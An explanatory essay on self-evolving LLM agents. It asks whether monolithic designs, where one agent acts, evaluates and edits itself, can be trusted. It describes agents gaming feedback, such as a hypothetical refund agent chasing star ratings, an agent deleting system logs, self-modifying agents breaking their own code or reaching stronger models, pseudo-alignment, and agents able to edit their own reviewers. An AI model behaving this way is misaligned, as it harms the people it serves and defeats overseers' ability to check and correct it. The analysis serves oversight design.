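# Self-evolving AI agents and the problem of trusting monolithic designs

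## How a self-evolving agent works and what makes a design monolithic

A self-evolving agent is a software system, built around a large language model, that makes lasting changes to itself in response to feedback without a person approving each change. It may add to its memory, reword its instructions, write new tools, reorder its steps, or retrain the model. Most of the research dates from 2023 onwards.

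A design is monolithic when one agent proposes what to do, does it, judges the result, and edits itself based on that judgment. Many self-evolving systems have this design. Researchers disagree about whether people can trust it, and the disagreement depends on how these agents work.

### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model on its own is a function that takes in text and returns text. It stores nothing between calls, so Monday's conversation affects Tuesday's only if other software adds it to the prompt.

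That other software is the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as the external execution system around a model, which determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its records and when the work stops. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Its examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which give a model access to files, a command line and web search so that it can write software. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the term "harness" is not yet settled. Some researchers say "scaffold" for much the same thing.

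A harness runs the model in a loop. A typical harness, described in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), first sets up the instructions and tools. It then gathers the conversation so far, sends it to the model and reads the output. If the output requests a tool, for example to open a file or search for a phrase, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. It condenses the conversation if it has grown too long, then repeats these steps until the model delivers an answer instead of requesting another tool. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) argues that a system without a loop is not an agent, only a generator that answers once and stops.

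The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* builds its opening instructions from separate blocks: the agent's identity, its memory from earlier sessions, guidance on each tool, facts about the machine, rules of behaviour including safety limits, and skills for particular fields. The model therefore receives text that the agent saved itself in the same document as the safety rules its developers wrote.

### Three conditions, and what each one rules out

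Most software that changes with use is not self-evolving. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) requires a self-evolving system to meet three conditions at once.

- **Feedback guides the change.** A score, a written critique or an outcome has to steer the agent towards better performance. This rules out systems that merely accumulate records. Lin and colleagues put retrieval-augmented generation here, the common technique of looking up stored documents and adding them to the prompt. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) draws the same line: storage alone does not count until the record feeds an update that later work uses.
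- **The change persists across sessions.** A chatbot that adapts to its user within one conversation and starts afresh in the next fails this condition.
- **No person approves each step.** The agent itself settles when to change and what to change. This rules out InstructGPT, the model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences: its changes had a direction and they lasted, but people ran the process. Designers may still set outer limits, such as which parts the agent can touch.

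The third condition is contested. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, called evolution with no human intervention an aspiration, not yet the norm, and included everything from "proto-evolution" to "strong self-evolution". *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* also allows humans to approve updates. The stricter reading suits a question about trust because trusting an agent is hardest when no person looks at each change.

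Another survey, *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents*, defines these agents as systems that improve themselves "while preserving safety". Preserving safety is a reasonable design goal, but including it in the definition excludes any agent that becomes less safe through its own updates. Under that definition, we could not ask how often self-evolving agents become less safe, so the three conditions do not require an agent to stay safe.

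### One cycle of change

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, write the state of an agent at step $t$ as

$$A_t = (\Theta_t, M_t, T_t, W_t).$$

Here $\Theta_t$ is the model (its weights, the numbers that training adjusts), $M_t$ is memory (including the instructions in the prompt), $T_t$ is tools and saved skills, and $W_t$ is workflow (the order of steps and the routing of work between agents). *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) sorts current research under the same four headings. An update is a lasting change the agent makes to any of the four.

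In slightly simplified form, one cycle runs as follows.

1. **Act.** Given a goal $g_t$ and an observation $o_t$, the agent works on the task and leaves a trajectory $\tau_t$, the record of what it did and what came back.
2. **Receive feedback.** The task, a user or another model supplies a signal $f_t$ about how it went.
3. **Propose.** From its state, the trajectory and the feedback, the agent drafts a set of candidate updates, $\Delta_t = P(A_t, \tau_t, f_t)$.
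4. **Select.** A selection rule picks one candidate $\delta_t^{*}$ from the set, or none. It draws on an estimate of usefulness, $\hat{u}_t$, and on a condition $c_t$ for what the system permits.
5. **Commit.** The chosen update takes effect: $A_{t+1} = U(A_t, \delta_t^{*})$. The next task meets a different agent.

Chen and colleagues keep $\hat{u}_t$ separate from $c_t$ because evidence that an update works is not permission to use it everywhere. Lin and colleagues note that parts of the updating procedure can belong to the state it updates. Such an agent can change how it updates itself, although the notation makes the procedures $P$ and $U$ look fixed and external to the agent.

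In a hypothetical example of this cycle, an online shop runs an agent that answers complaints. The agent can look up orders and issue refunds, which the shop's policy allows for faulty goods within 30 days of delivery. Customers rate each conversation from one to five stars. The harness lets the agent save lessons and loads them into every later conversation.

A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent finds that the order is five days old and refunds it (act), and the customer leaves five stars (feedback). Over the next few weeks, refunds bring four or five stars and refusals one or two. From its records, the agent drafts three lessons: explain the policy earlier, apologise before refusing, and "when a customer is unhappy, grant a refund" (propose). It estimates the rating each would bring, picks the third because its estimate is by far the highest (select), and saves it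 to memory (commit). The next day, someone complains about a pair of shoes after wearing them for a year. The agent refunds the shoes and gets another five-star rating, which counts as further evidence for the rule.

Nobody attacked this agent, and every step worked as designed. The lesson was true of the early refunds because they mostly went to people with valid claims, but the rule left out that condition. Chen and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which sound information becomes unsafe when an update extends its use beyond the circumstances in which it held. In their notation, neither $\hat{u}_t$ nor $c_t$ included the shop's losses. The value of $\hat{u}_t$ was high because stars measure how pleased customers are, and $c_t$ contained no check against the refund policy.

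### Updates to memory, tools, code and weights

An early research system turns particular cases into general rules much as the fictional refund agent does. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that attempts practice tasks, compares its failures with its successes, and keeps a numbered list of rules for future tasks. The model can add a rule, edit one, or vote one up or down. A new rule starts with a count of two and drops off the list when its count reaches zero. The prompt tells the model not to mention the trials behind a rule, because all rules should be "GENERALLY APPLICABLE". This helps a lesson carry over to new tasks, but it also removes the details that might have shown where the lesson stops applying, which is how the refund rule went wrong.

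*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a slightly older system, has the model write a short critique of each failed attempt and read it before trying again. With this memory, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. Lin and colleagues count it as self-evolving, though its persistence is borderline because the agent usually keeps one to three critiques, for retries of the same task, while ExpeL's rules carry over between tasks.

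The standard example of an agent that builds its own tools is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which plays Minecraft. It used GPT-4 to write a small program for each new task, run it in the game, and revise it to fix errors. A second GPT-4 instance checked whether the program had achieved the task, and successful programs were added to a library of skills that later programs could call. In a new world, Voyager crafted a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after an average of 19 rounds of prompting. Without the library, it succeeded in two of three attempts and needed 36 rounds.

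Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, went further and let the agent rewrite its own running code. Their equations show the difference. In an ordinary learning agent a fixed procedure $I$ improves the policy $\pi$ (the agent's way of solving the task) from a score $r_t$:

$$\pi_{t+1} = I(\pi_t, r_t).$$

In Gödel Agent the procedure is itself subject to revision, under a stated goal $g$:

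$$(\pi_{t+1}, I_{t+1}) = I_t(\pi_t, I_t, r_t, g).$$

With GPT-3.5 as its model, the agent scored 64.2% on a multilingual mathematics test, against 53.4% for the best system with a fixed improvement procedure. An unrestricted version scored 90.6%. On some tasks, this version had started calling stronger models such as GPT-4o, and Yin and colleagues attributed its gains across their tests mainly to this. In their 100 optimisation trials on the mathematics test, performance dipped at some point in 92. Fourteen trials ended with a worse agent than they began with, and four crashed, typically after the agent had broken the code it uses to improve itself.

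In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues used a model's grades of its own answers to change its weights. The model, a version of Meta's Llama 2, writes four answers to a prompt and grades each out of five. Training on the best and worst answers then shifts the weights towards the better one. Over successive versions, the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Because GPT-4 made the comparison, this gain does not rest on the trained model's own grades. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, a weakness that *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addressed by having the model grade single steps of reasoning. The 2024 self-rewarding model is a borderline case of autonomy because the researchers fixed the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, a separate, unchanging model wrote the new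 prompts.

All of these systems use models that are several generations old by 2026. Newer systems run the cycle on longer, more open-ended tasks. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), the agent chooses in each round whether to try a new approach, refine its current solution or debug it. It draws on a library of skills, submits a solution to a benchmark for scoring, and records the lessons it judges worth keeping. Other systems update several parts of the agent together. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) describes SEARL, which trains a model's weights together with a memory of tools, and Tool-R0, which trains a task-setter and a solver together with no starting data. *ENGRAM* (2026) moves experience from memory into the weights. Before it deletes a memory, it compares the retrained model without that memory against the original model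 with it.

However, changes to weights are still mostly limited to research. Chen and colleagues observed in October 2026 that the parameters of deployed models still do not change automatically with new interactions. The updates to look for in a working product are therefore mostly in memory, tools and workflow, where saving a single sentence can be enough to count as an update.

### What makes a design monolithic

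*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent monolithic if it plans and acts within one loop. In a planner-executor design, by contrast, one agent plans and others carry out the steps. Single-agent and monolithic designs predominate in the 274 papers the survey covers. Once an agent can edit itself, trust also depends on whether the same agent judges the results and makes the edits. This section therefore uses "monolithic" more broadly, for a design in which a single agent, within one set of permissions, proposes, executes and evaluates actions and edits itself.

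Sorting the early systems by who holds these powers gives a more uneven picture than the shared label "self-evolving" suggests.

| System | Who proposes the update | Who evaluates | Who makes the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | The model | The task outcome, then the model's votes on its own rules | The agent's program, at the model's request |
| Voyager | The model | Game feedback and a second instance of GPT-4 | The agent's program, once the second instance approves |
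| Gödel Agent | The model | A score on test tasks; the agent judges whether to continue | The agent, in its own running code |
| Self-rewarding training | The model, through the answers it writes | The same model | A training procedure that the researchers set |

Gödel Agent comes closest to a purely monolithic design. The agent draws its own conclusions from its score, though the score comes from tasks that the researchers supplied. Voyager is less monolithic because, although one program has all the powers, its loop writes only to the skill library and leaves the researchers' instructions for the checker unchanged.

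Voyager also shows why counting agents settles little. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a follow-up, describes the original as three agents: one sets tasks, one writes code and one criticises. That sounds like a division of powers. Whether it is one depends on permissions, and the useful concept here is the trust domain: a part of a system whose components share permissions and can change one another. Xi (2026), in *Persona-Execution Separation*, calls the single-domain agent the default design. In the common arrangement where a lead agent delegates to sub-agents, Xi finds that the sub-agents' permissions are typically uniform, all or nothing. (Xi's own concern is with agents whose operators keep retuning them, which would fail the third condition above, but the vocabulary carries over.)

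Suppose the shop splits its refund agent into three: one talks to customers, one reviews proposed lessons, and one saves the approved ones to memory. The design is still monolithic if all three run under one account that can write to every file, including the reviewer's instructions. The first agent could then save a note that customer satisfaction comes before everything else. If the harness loads that note for all three, the reviewer will judge lessons by a standard set by the agent it reviews.

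Conversely, a divided system can contain just one model. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes an agent that may request authorisation but cannot modify the policy, the evaluator, the audit log or the shutdown channel. These run under a different administrative identity and, in high-risk systems, on a separate machine or behind a separate security boundary. This design exists only on paper. *VeriEvolve* (2026) separates only the scoring. It builds automatic checks, freezes them, and then lets the agent's workflows evolve against them. In tests on 48 tasks with files and databases, the frozen checks guided improvements that an external verifier also measured.

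*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) suggests that even small teams can approximate the separation with separate keys, outside auditors or observers with read-only access.

The information that passes between an agent and its rules matters as much as where the boundary between them lies. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), another design that exists only on paper, denies its planning agents write access to the rules that govern them. The paper concedes that an agent can still get a false verdict from an unaltered rule by giving it false context.

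The shop could apply all of this by running the one model it already has under two accounts. Under the first account, the model talks to customers and drafts lessons but cannot save them. Under the second, it reviews each draft alongside the refund policy, and only this account can write to memory. The payment service refuses any refund after 30 days, and it reads the delivery date from the shop's own records, not from the agent's message. The second copy of the model has the same weights as the first and perhaps the same blind spots, so it might well approve the rule about unhappy customers, but the payment service would still refuse a refund for the year-old shoes.

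## The case against a single self-editing agent, and the case for it

Critics of monolithic designs argue that an agent's mistakes become actions in the world, that nobody outside the agent is well placed to catch them, and that the same agent then has to find and repair them. Defenders accept much of this, but answer that splitting an agent up creates new ways to fail and that a divided system still depends on how the models inside it tend to behave. The critics rely mostly on surveys, which describe failures more often than they measure them. The defenders have more experiments, but these mostly measure whether agents finish tasks, not whether they do harm.

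### Errors become acts

When a chatbot states something false, the reader has a chance to check it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed et al., 2026) points out that an agent with access to a bank account or a clinical system can turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices.

*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo et al., 2025) describes a case in which a user asked an agent built on AutoGPT, an early open-source agent program, to free up disk space by cleaning the logs. The agent planned several steps and then ran a command that deleted the machine's log directory, including critical system records, and the machine became unstable. The request was harmless and no attacker was involved.

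Any agent with a command line can do this, whether or not it edits itself. A self-editing agent can also cause harm by storing a wrong conclusion and later reading it back as fact. Su and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that reflects after each conversation. It was trained to calm disputes, but it learns that a quick refund ends the conversation and starts issuing refunds whether or not customers are owed them. Like the shop's refund agent, which chased star ratings, it learned a rule that worked in its original setting and failed elsewhere. The survey names no company and gives no figures, so the example shows how such a failure could happen but not how often it does.

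Critics expect the problem to grow, because people give a more capable agent more tools and longer tasks, and a more autonomous agent applies a lesson more times before anyone checks its work. But better models also make fewer mistakes per step. Suppose an upgrade halves the shop agent's error rate, from 2% of conversations to 1%, and the shop responds by reviewing its work every four weeks instead of every week. At 500 conversations a week, the number of errors between reviews rises from 10 to 20. This step of the argument therefore depends on how people deploy agents, and holds only if they extend an agent's freedom faster than its reliability improves. That seems likely, since reliability is the usual reason for extending it.

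Average error rates also understate the harm a bad lesson does. A bad rule causes an error every time its condition comes up, while ordinary errors are scattered across cases, and some cancel out or have no effect.

### Oversight falls behind

Developers normally know how far to trust a test score because they keep the test apart from the system they are testing. If they settle on a system first and then draw $n$ test cases independently, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the score can be. Where $e$ is the system's true error rate and $\hat{e}$ is its error rate on the test,

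$$\Pr(|\hat{e} - e| > \varepsilon) \le 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2).$$

With 1,000 cases, the chance that the score is off by more than five percentage points is at most about 1.3%.

A monolithic self-evolving agent breaks the conditions for this. The policy being improved generates its own data, so once the shop's agent refunds everybody, it collects no more evidence about how customers react to a well-explained refusal. It also does the evaluating, or can edit whatever does. And it writes the candidate updates, so the range of options changes with every update it adopts. A high score is therefore no longer a reason to believe that the agent is getting better, although this doesn't show that it is getting worse.

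The objection applies in full only to a purely monolithic agent. Even Gödel Agent had an external score, which restores some of the assurance. However, an agent that tries many updates against the same tasks can end up with an update that suits only those tasks.

People are also slower than agents. Syed and colleagues build this into their definition of an agentic system, in which human oversight happens far less often than the agent acts. They call the result "reduced oversight density", meaning that misbehaviour can persist across many steps between human checkpoints. Asking people to approve more steps helps less than it might. Syed and colleagues list two problems for designs that keep a person in the loop: approval fatigue, where people stop reading a stream of requests, and automation bias, where they defer to the machine's output over their own judgment.

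An agent's updates to itself are harder to monitor than its actions. A refund, for example, leaves a payment record. Su and colleagues note that updates made through reflection have no external trigger, which makes them difficult to monitor, audit or revert. A shop manager can see that a conversation took place without knowing that the agent drew a lesson from it.

The work of reviewing an agent's changes grows with use. If an employee needs 15 minutes to compare a proposed lesson with the refund policy and some past cases, ten lessons a day take two and a half hours. A hundred take 25 hours, which is more than three people can do in a working day. Each review also gets harder as the agent becomes more capable, because anyone can read a reworded instruction but few people can quickly judge a change to a thousand lines of the agent's code. Another model could review the changes fast enough,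 but it is unclear whether one model can reliably check another.

### The agent that failed writes the repair

When an agent fails, someone has to notice the failure, find the cause and restore a good state. In a monolithic design, the agent does all of this itself. It reads records that it wrote and interprets them using lessons that may have caused the failure. Su and colleagues warn that an agent may adopt a harmful action as a normal strategy if it misremembers the action as a success, and that summaries that leave out details of past goals can gradually change those goals.

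Suppose the shop tells its agent that losses are rising and asks it to fix the problem. The agent finds in its memory that refunds reliably earned five stars, and concludes that the stock must be faulty. It gets the diagnosis wrong because the mistake is in the records it relies on. The log-deletion case is worse, because the command destroyed records that an investigator would have needed. An agent can also lose the ability to repair itself, as Gödel Agent did when it broke its own self-improvement code.

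Recovery gets harder the longer an agent runs, because later lessons build on earlier ones. After the refund rule, the agent might add an instruction to skip checking delivery dates, which makes sense only if every unhappy customer gets a refund anyway. Deleting the refund rule would leave that instruction in place. An agent with more tools also has more effects outside itself, and restoring an older copy of its memory does not recover money it has already paid out. Su and colleagues observe that many agents lack robust ways to roll back their actions, or even a contained environment in which to run them.

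Of the three steps, this one is the easiest to answer without splitting up the agent. A hosting company can keep earlier versions of the agent where it cannot reach them, and a person can decide when to restore one. This does take one power away from the agent, but it can still plan, act, judge and edit as before.

### Do autonomy, controllability and robustness pull apart?

In their survey, Su and colleagues trace many of these failures to a tension among three properties, a "trade-off triangle" that sets the boundaries of safe behaviour. Autonomy is the agent's ability to plan and act without human intervention. Controllability is people's ability to interpret, verify and override what it does. Robustness is its ability to keep working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. If Su and colleagues are right, a designer who improves one property weakens another, and rearranging an agent's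 parts only changes which one is weakened.

The survey gives reasons for two of the three trade-offs between autonomy, robustness and controllability. It argues that greater autonomy makes behaviour harder to interpret, verify or override, and that greater robustness often requires a more complicated and less transparent architecture, which hinders oversight. These are two separate claims about what makes an agent hard to control. The survey gives no reason why a more autonomous agent should be less robust, and it could easily be more so. For example, an agent that may try another route without asking could recover from a broken web page.

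The claim about autonomy is partly true by definition, because if autonomy means acting without approval, more autonomy means less approval. But people can override an agent without approving each step. A shop that can stop its agent at any moment and restore yesterday's memory has a good deal of control over it, even if the agent never asks permission.

The claim about robustness has simple exceptions. A payment service that refuses refunds after 30 days makes the shop more robust if its agent learns a bad lesson, and anyone can read the one-line rule.

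The survey does contain mathematics from which someone might have tried to derive the triangle. It models an agent as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent looks for a policy $\pi$ that earns as much reward as possible while keeping several kinds of cost within budget:

$$\text{maximise } V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K_i(\pi) \le b_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $V(\pi)$ is the total reward the agent can expect from following $\pi$, $K_i(\pi)$ is the expected total of one kind of cost, such as money lost, and $b_i$ is the budget for that cost. Both totals give less weight to the distant future. Lowering a budget can rule out policies but cannot add any, so the best achievable reward can only fall or stay the same. This is a trade-off between performance and safety limits. However, the model has no quantities for autonomy, controllability or robustness, and Su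 and colleagues neither derive the triangle from it nor measure those three properties in any agent.

The triangle therefore describes a pattern. It may help a designer look for hidden drawbacks, but it gives no reason to think that every design must have them. Su and colleagues seem to agree, since they propose an architecture meant to ease the tension. A narrower claim does come with a mechanism: when an agent acts more often than people can check, and nothing replaces their checks, people have less control over it. This is the critics' point about oversight, and a designer can respond by adding a different kind of check.

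### Every division adds a channel

The first argument for a single agent is that dividing its work among several creates new problems. Shahriar and colleagues note that spreading the loop over several agents allows specialisation and parallel work, but also adds a communication channel and makes it harder to trace the system's behaviour to any one component. Su and colleagues give an illustration in which several assistants manage computing infrastructure. One broadcasts a false alarm about resources, based on readings it made up. The others trust the message, move their workloads and destabilise the system.

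Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put the cost of a channel in terms of information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $X$ everything the first agent has read, and $M$ the message it passes on. Since $M$ depends on $Y$ only through $X$, a result known as the data processing inequality gives

$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;X),$$

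where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary cannot reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. It follows that a single agent with the same budget of reasoning text should use information at least as efficiently as a team, provided that it makes perfect use of what it has read. Tran and Kiela compared single agents with several kinds of team on questions that require combining multiple facts, using three families of models. With equal budgets, the single agents matched or beat the teams, which suggests that many earlier reports of better teamwork reflected extra computation.

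Defenders of the monolithic design cannot say that one agent always works better. Real models use long contexts imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela's own theory predicts that teams become competitive as that use degrades. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares what one agent loses as its context fills with what a team loses each time one agent hands its notes to the next. The paper tests its model on only one task, reconciling a ledger, and with only one language model. But it also cites a proof that a team's relative advantage grows without limit as tasks get deeper, and a system that completed a million-step task without error by breaking it into single steps.

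### What happened when researchers compared teams with single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest controlled comparison among these studies, found that results depended heavily on the task. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, design and task set, using the same tools and matched computing budgets. In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a lead agent called an orchestrator hands out work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team combines an orchestrator with some direct exchange between agents. The table gives average results for four of the six task sets, with each team's change relative to the single agent.

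| Task set | Single agent's score | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can research in parallel, but crafting does not. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the item. A team gave the recipe to one agent, had another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and left the crafting to a third. The messages about this division took up budget that the single agent used for the task. On the two remaining task sets, software repair and command-line work, teams ranged from 19% worse to 2% better, though each result comes from only 20 tasks.

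Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This supports the case for a single agent, because better models push more tasks past that threshold. The table fits the pattern, but crafting is both above the threshold and strictly sequential, and with only a handful of task sets it is hard to tell which of the two explains the result. The regression behind the finding accounts for about 37% of the variation in performance. It is better at ranking designs, and picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. The models in the main comparison, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 or earlier.

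Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These numbers estimate, from the text the agents produced as they worked, how much extra computation coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as many tasks. To compare task failures, the study divides a team's error rate by the single agent's. This ratio is typically between 1.1 and 1.3, but it can fall below 1. In financial analysis, the error rate fell from 65.1% for the single agent to 36.9% for the centralised team, a ratio of 0.57. In crafting, it rose from 43.2% to 71.8%, a ratio of 1.66.

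Critics and defenders can both cite these results. The independent teams, whose agents didn't check each other's work, did worst in every row of the table, and Kim and colleagues credit the orchestrator's checks with containing errors. That supports the critics' demand that someone other than the author judge a piece of work. But even with an orchestrator, the crafting teams scored only half as well as a single agent.

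### How teams fail to correct themselves

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines how teams of agents fail. Human experts identified 14 failure modes, and a language model then used them to classify 1,642 records of work by seven multi-agent frameworks. The modes fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. Some frameworks had agents dedicated to verification, but these often checked only superficially. The study used mostly models of the GPT-4 generation and ran no single agents for comparison, so it cannot show that teams fail more than single agents do. Cemri and colleagues blame the organisation of the teams more than the models, and redesigning the teams raised performance by up to 15.6%. This somewhat helps the critics of single agents,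 because people can fix poor organisation.

Later work suggests that correction is the hard part. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed discussions among agents on subjects from medicine to finance. Many failures emerged only after agents had seen one another's answers, when the group settled too early, kept a wrong framing or dropped a correct minority answer. First-round mistakes were not the main problem. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases from a forecasting experiment. In one, peer criticism eliminated a correct minority view. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

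These failures matter for the proposal to have one agent review another's updates, because a reviewer is useful only if it sticks to a correct objection. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents tend to conform, which produces false consensus, and that agents built on similar models share weaknesses, so the same input can mislead all of them at once. The shop that runs one model under two accounts is exposed to both problems. The paper offers guidance for organisations and does not measure how often either problem occurs.

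*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers that each work as designed, so checking the parts cannot replace checking the whole. Tracing a failure to its source is also very hard, as *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) found when it tested three automated methods of identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step, using annotated failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. A single agent at least leaves one continuous record, but that record is written by the same agent being investigated.

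Splitting a system into separate agents also removes some failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares teams that share a workspace with agents that each keep a private state. Private state creates failures that cannot occur in a shared workspace. However, two known problems in shared systems, repeating steps and losing the conversation history, do not arise in the same way when each agent holds its own context.

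These results count only partly against the critics, who want to divide power, because most of these teams divided labour. Kim and colleagues gave every design the same tools and a shared environment, so a second agent was another worker rather than a party with the sole right to approve a change. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) merges a team into one agent by turning each member's role into a skill that the agent can call. On mathematics, programming and question-answering tests, accuracy stayed similar while the agent used 54% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process). This is a clear gain for getting work done. But if one of those roles is a reviewer, the agent now calls its own reviewer and, in a self-evolving system, may be able to edit it, a loss of independence that an accuracy test would not detect.

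The information-theoretic argument is also weaker against a reviewer than against a colleague, because it concerns an agent that receives only a message. A reviewer that looks up the delivery date in the shop's own records has evidence that never passed through the first agent, and the inequality doesn't limit what that evidence adds. Equal budgets are a fair way to test whether a team works more efficiently, but a safety check should be judged by comparing its cost with the harm it prevents. A shop may sensibly pay more for a slower system that stops bad refunds.

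### Should alignment come first?

Defenders also argue that, however well teams perform, each of the critics' remedies relies at some point on a model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave across situations. A reviewing agent is itself a model. Rules that the agent cannot edit cover only the acts that somebody foresaw. Tests sample behaviour only under test conditions, and people who approve updates often work from descriptions that the agent wrote. These safeguards catch mistakes by a model that is disposed to serve the purpose behind its rules, but a self-evolving agent without that disposition can keep looking for gaps and remember the ones it finds. Defenders therefore think developers should first align the model, so that its conduct fits what people intend, and treat monitoring and separation as a second line of defence.

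Su and colleagues take a position close to this. They argue that future agents should not depend solely on access controls and filters, and call for "intrinsic safety", in which an agent anticipates risks and regulates itself. Their proposed design, the Reflective Risk-Aware Agent Architecture, predicts the outcome of each possible action and estimates its reward $Q_R(a)$ and its cost $Q_C(a)$. In the simplest case, with one kind of cost and a budget $b$ for it, the agent takes the action with the highest score

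$$S(a) = Q_R(a) - \lambda\,\bigl(Q_C(a) - b\bigr),$$

and then changes the weight $\lambda$ to

$$\lambda' = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(Q_C(a) - b)\bigr).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty on risk. When the estimated cost exceeds the budget, $\lambda$ rises at a rate set by $\eta$, and costly actions become less attractive. When the cost is below budget, $\lambda$ falls, though never below zero. In the shop, a run of expensive refunds would raise $\lambda$ until refusing a doubtful claim scored better than granting it.

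The survey describes this architecture but reports no test of it. Su and colleagues cite a result that, under standard conditions, the procedure converges to a policy that comes close to respecting the budgets, but this depends on accurate cost estimates. An agent that has learned to ignore the shop's losses will estimate that a refund costs almost nothing, so the penalty for exceeding the budget will never rise. The safeguard fails because it relies on the same judgment it was meant to correct.

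Shahriar and colleagues report that a model's safety training does not transfer reliably once developers give the model tools, memory and autonomy. In the offensive security systems they surveyed, the base model often refuses a task when asked directly, while the agent built around it carries the task out. A self-evolving agent keeps changing its memory and tools after release, so what its developers learned about how it tends to behave may go out of date.

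No one can observe an agent's disposition directly, and Su and colleagues themselves warn of "pseudo-alignment", where cooperative behaviour hides a misaligned aim. To put alignment first, developers therefore need evidence that they have achieved it. If the agent produces that evidence, the critics' objection about oversight applies again.

The claim that every remedy depends on dispositions is also too broad, because the payment service enforces the 30-day limit whatever the agent is inclined to do. Defenders have a stronger case where a decision takes judgment, such as whether a kettle arrived cracked or whether a lesson applies beyond the cases behind it. No simple rule settles those questions, so the shop has to rely on a model or a person. Su and colleagues accept a mixture of safeguards. Their architecture includes a filter that blocks unsafe plans, and they want future reflective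 agents to have limits on self-modification and an outside veto. The practical dispute is about which safeguard to rely on most, and that depends on three questions of fact.

### Three questions of fact

**Do an agent's own updates make it less safe?** The case for breaking up the agent is much less urgent if an aligned agent stays aligned through thousands of updates, because careful work before release would then do much to keep it safe. But if ordinary, well-meant updates make the agent less safe, aligning it before release isn't enough. Researchers can test this by giving the same agent the same harmful requests before and after it has learned from harmless work.

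The studies of teamwork give reasons to doubt that separated parts check one another, but few of them gave one part the sole power to refuse an update. A direct test would mix harmful updates with useful ones and compare how many of each are let through by a separate reviewer and by an agent that reviews itself. It would also have to vary whether the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent, since shared blind spots are the main reason defenders of a single agent expect little from a separate reviewer.

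**Can people undo a failure?** A monolithic design is easier to accept if people can detect a bad update quickly and restore both the agent and its surroundings, because its mistakes are then temporary. The shop could let its agent experiment and restore last week's version whenever it gave too many refunds, but it would still have to ask customers to return the money.

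## The case for dividing powers among separate roles

One remedy for a monolithic design is separation of duties, under which no single party may both propose and approve a sensitive action. For example, the person who orders stock for a company does not also approve the payment, so a false order gets through only if two people make the same mistake or agree to cheat. Separating duties is harder in a self-evolving agent than in an office, because the agent's sensitive actions include changes to itself.

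### Where the rule comes from

Separation of duties began in accounting. Clark and Wilson (1987) made it a principle of computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military systems mainly protected secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about false records. As defences, they proposed letting staff change important data only through approved programs that keep the accounts consistent, and having different people perform the separate steps of a transaction. In a purchase, for example, one employee authorises the order, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises payment.

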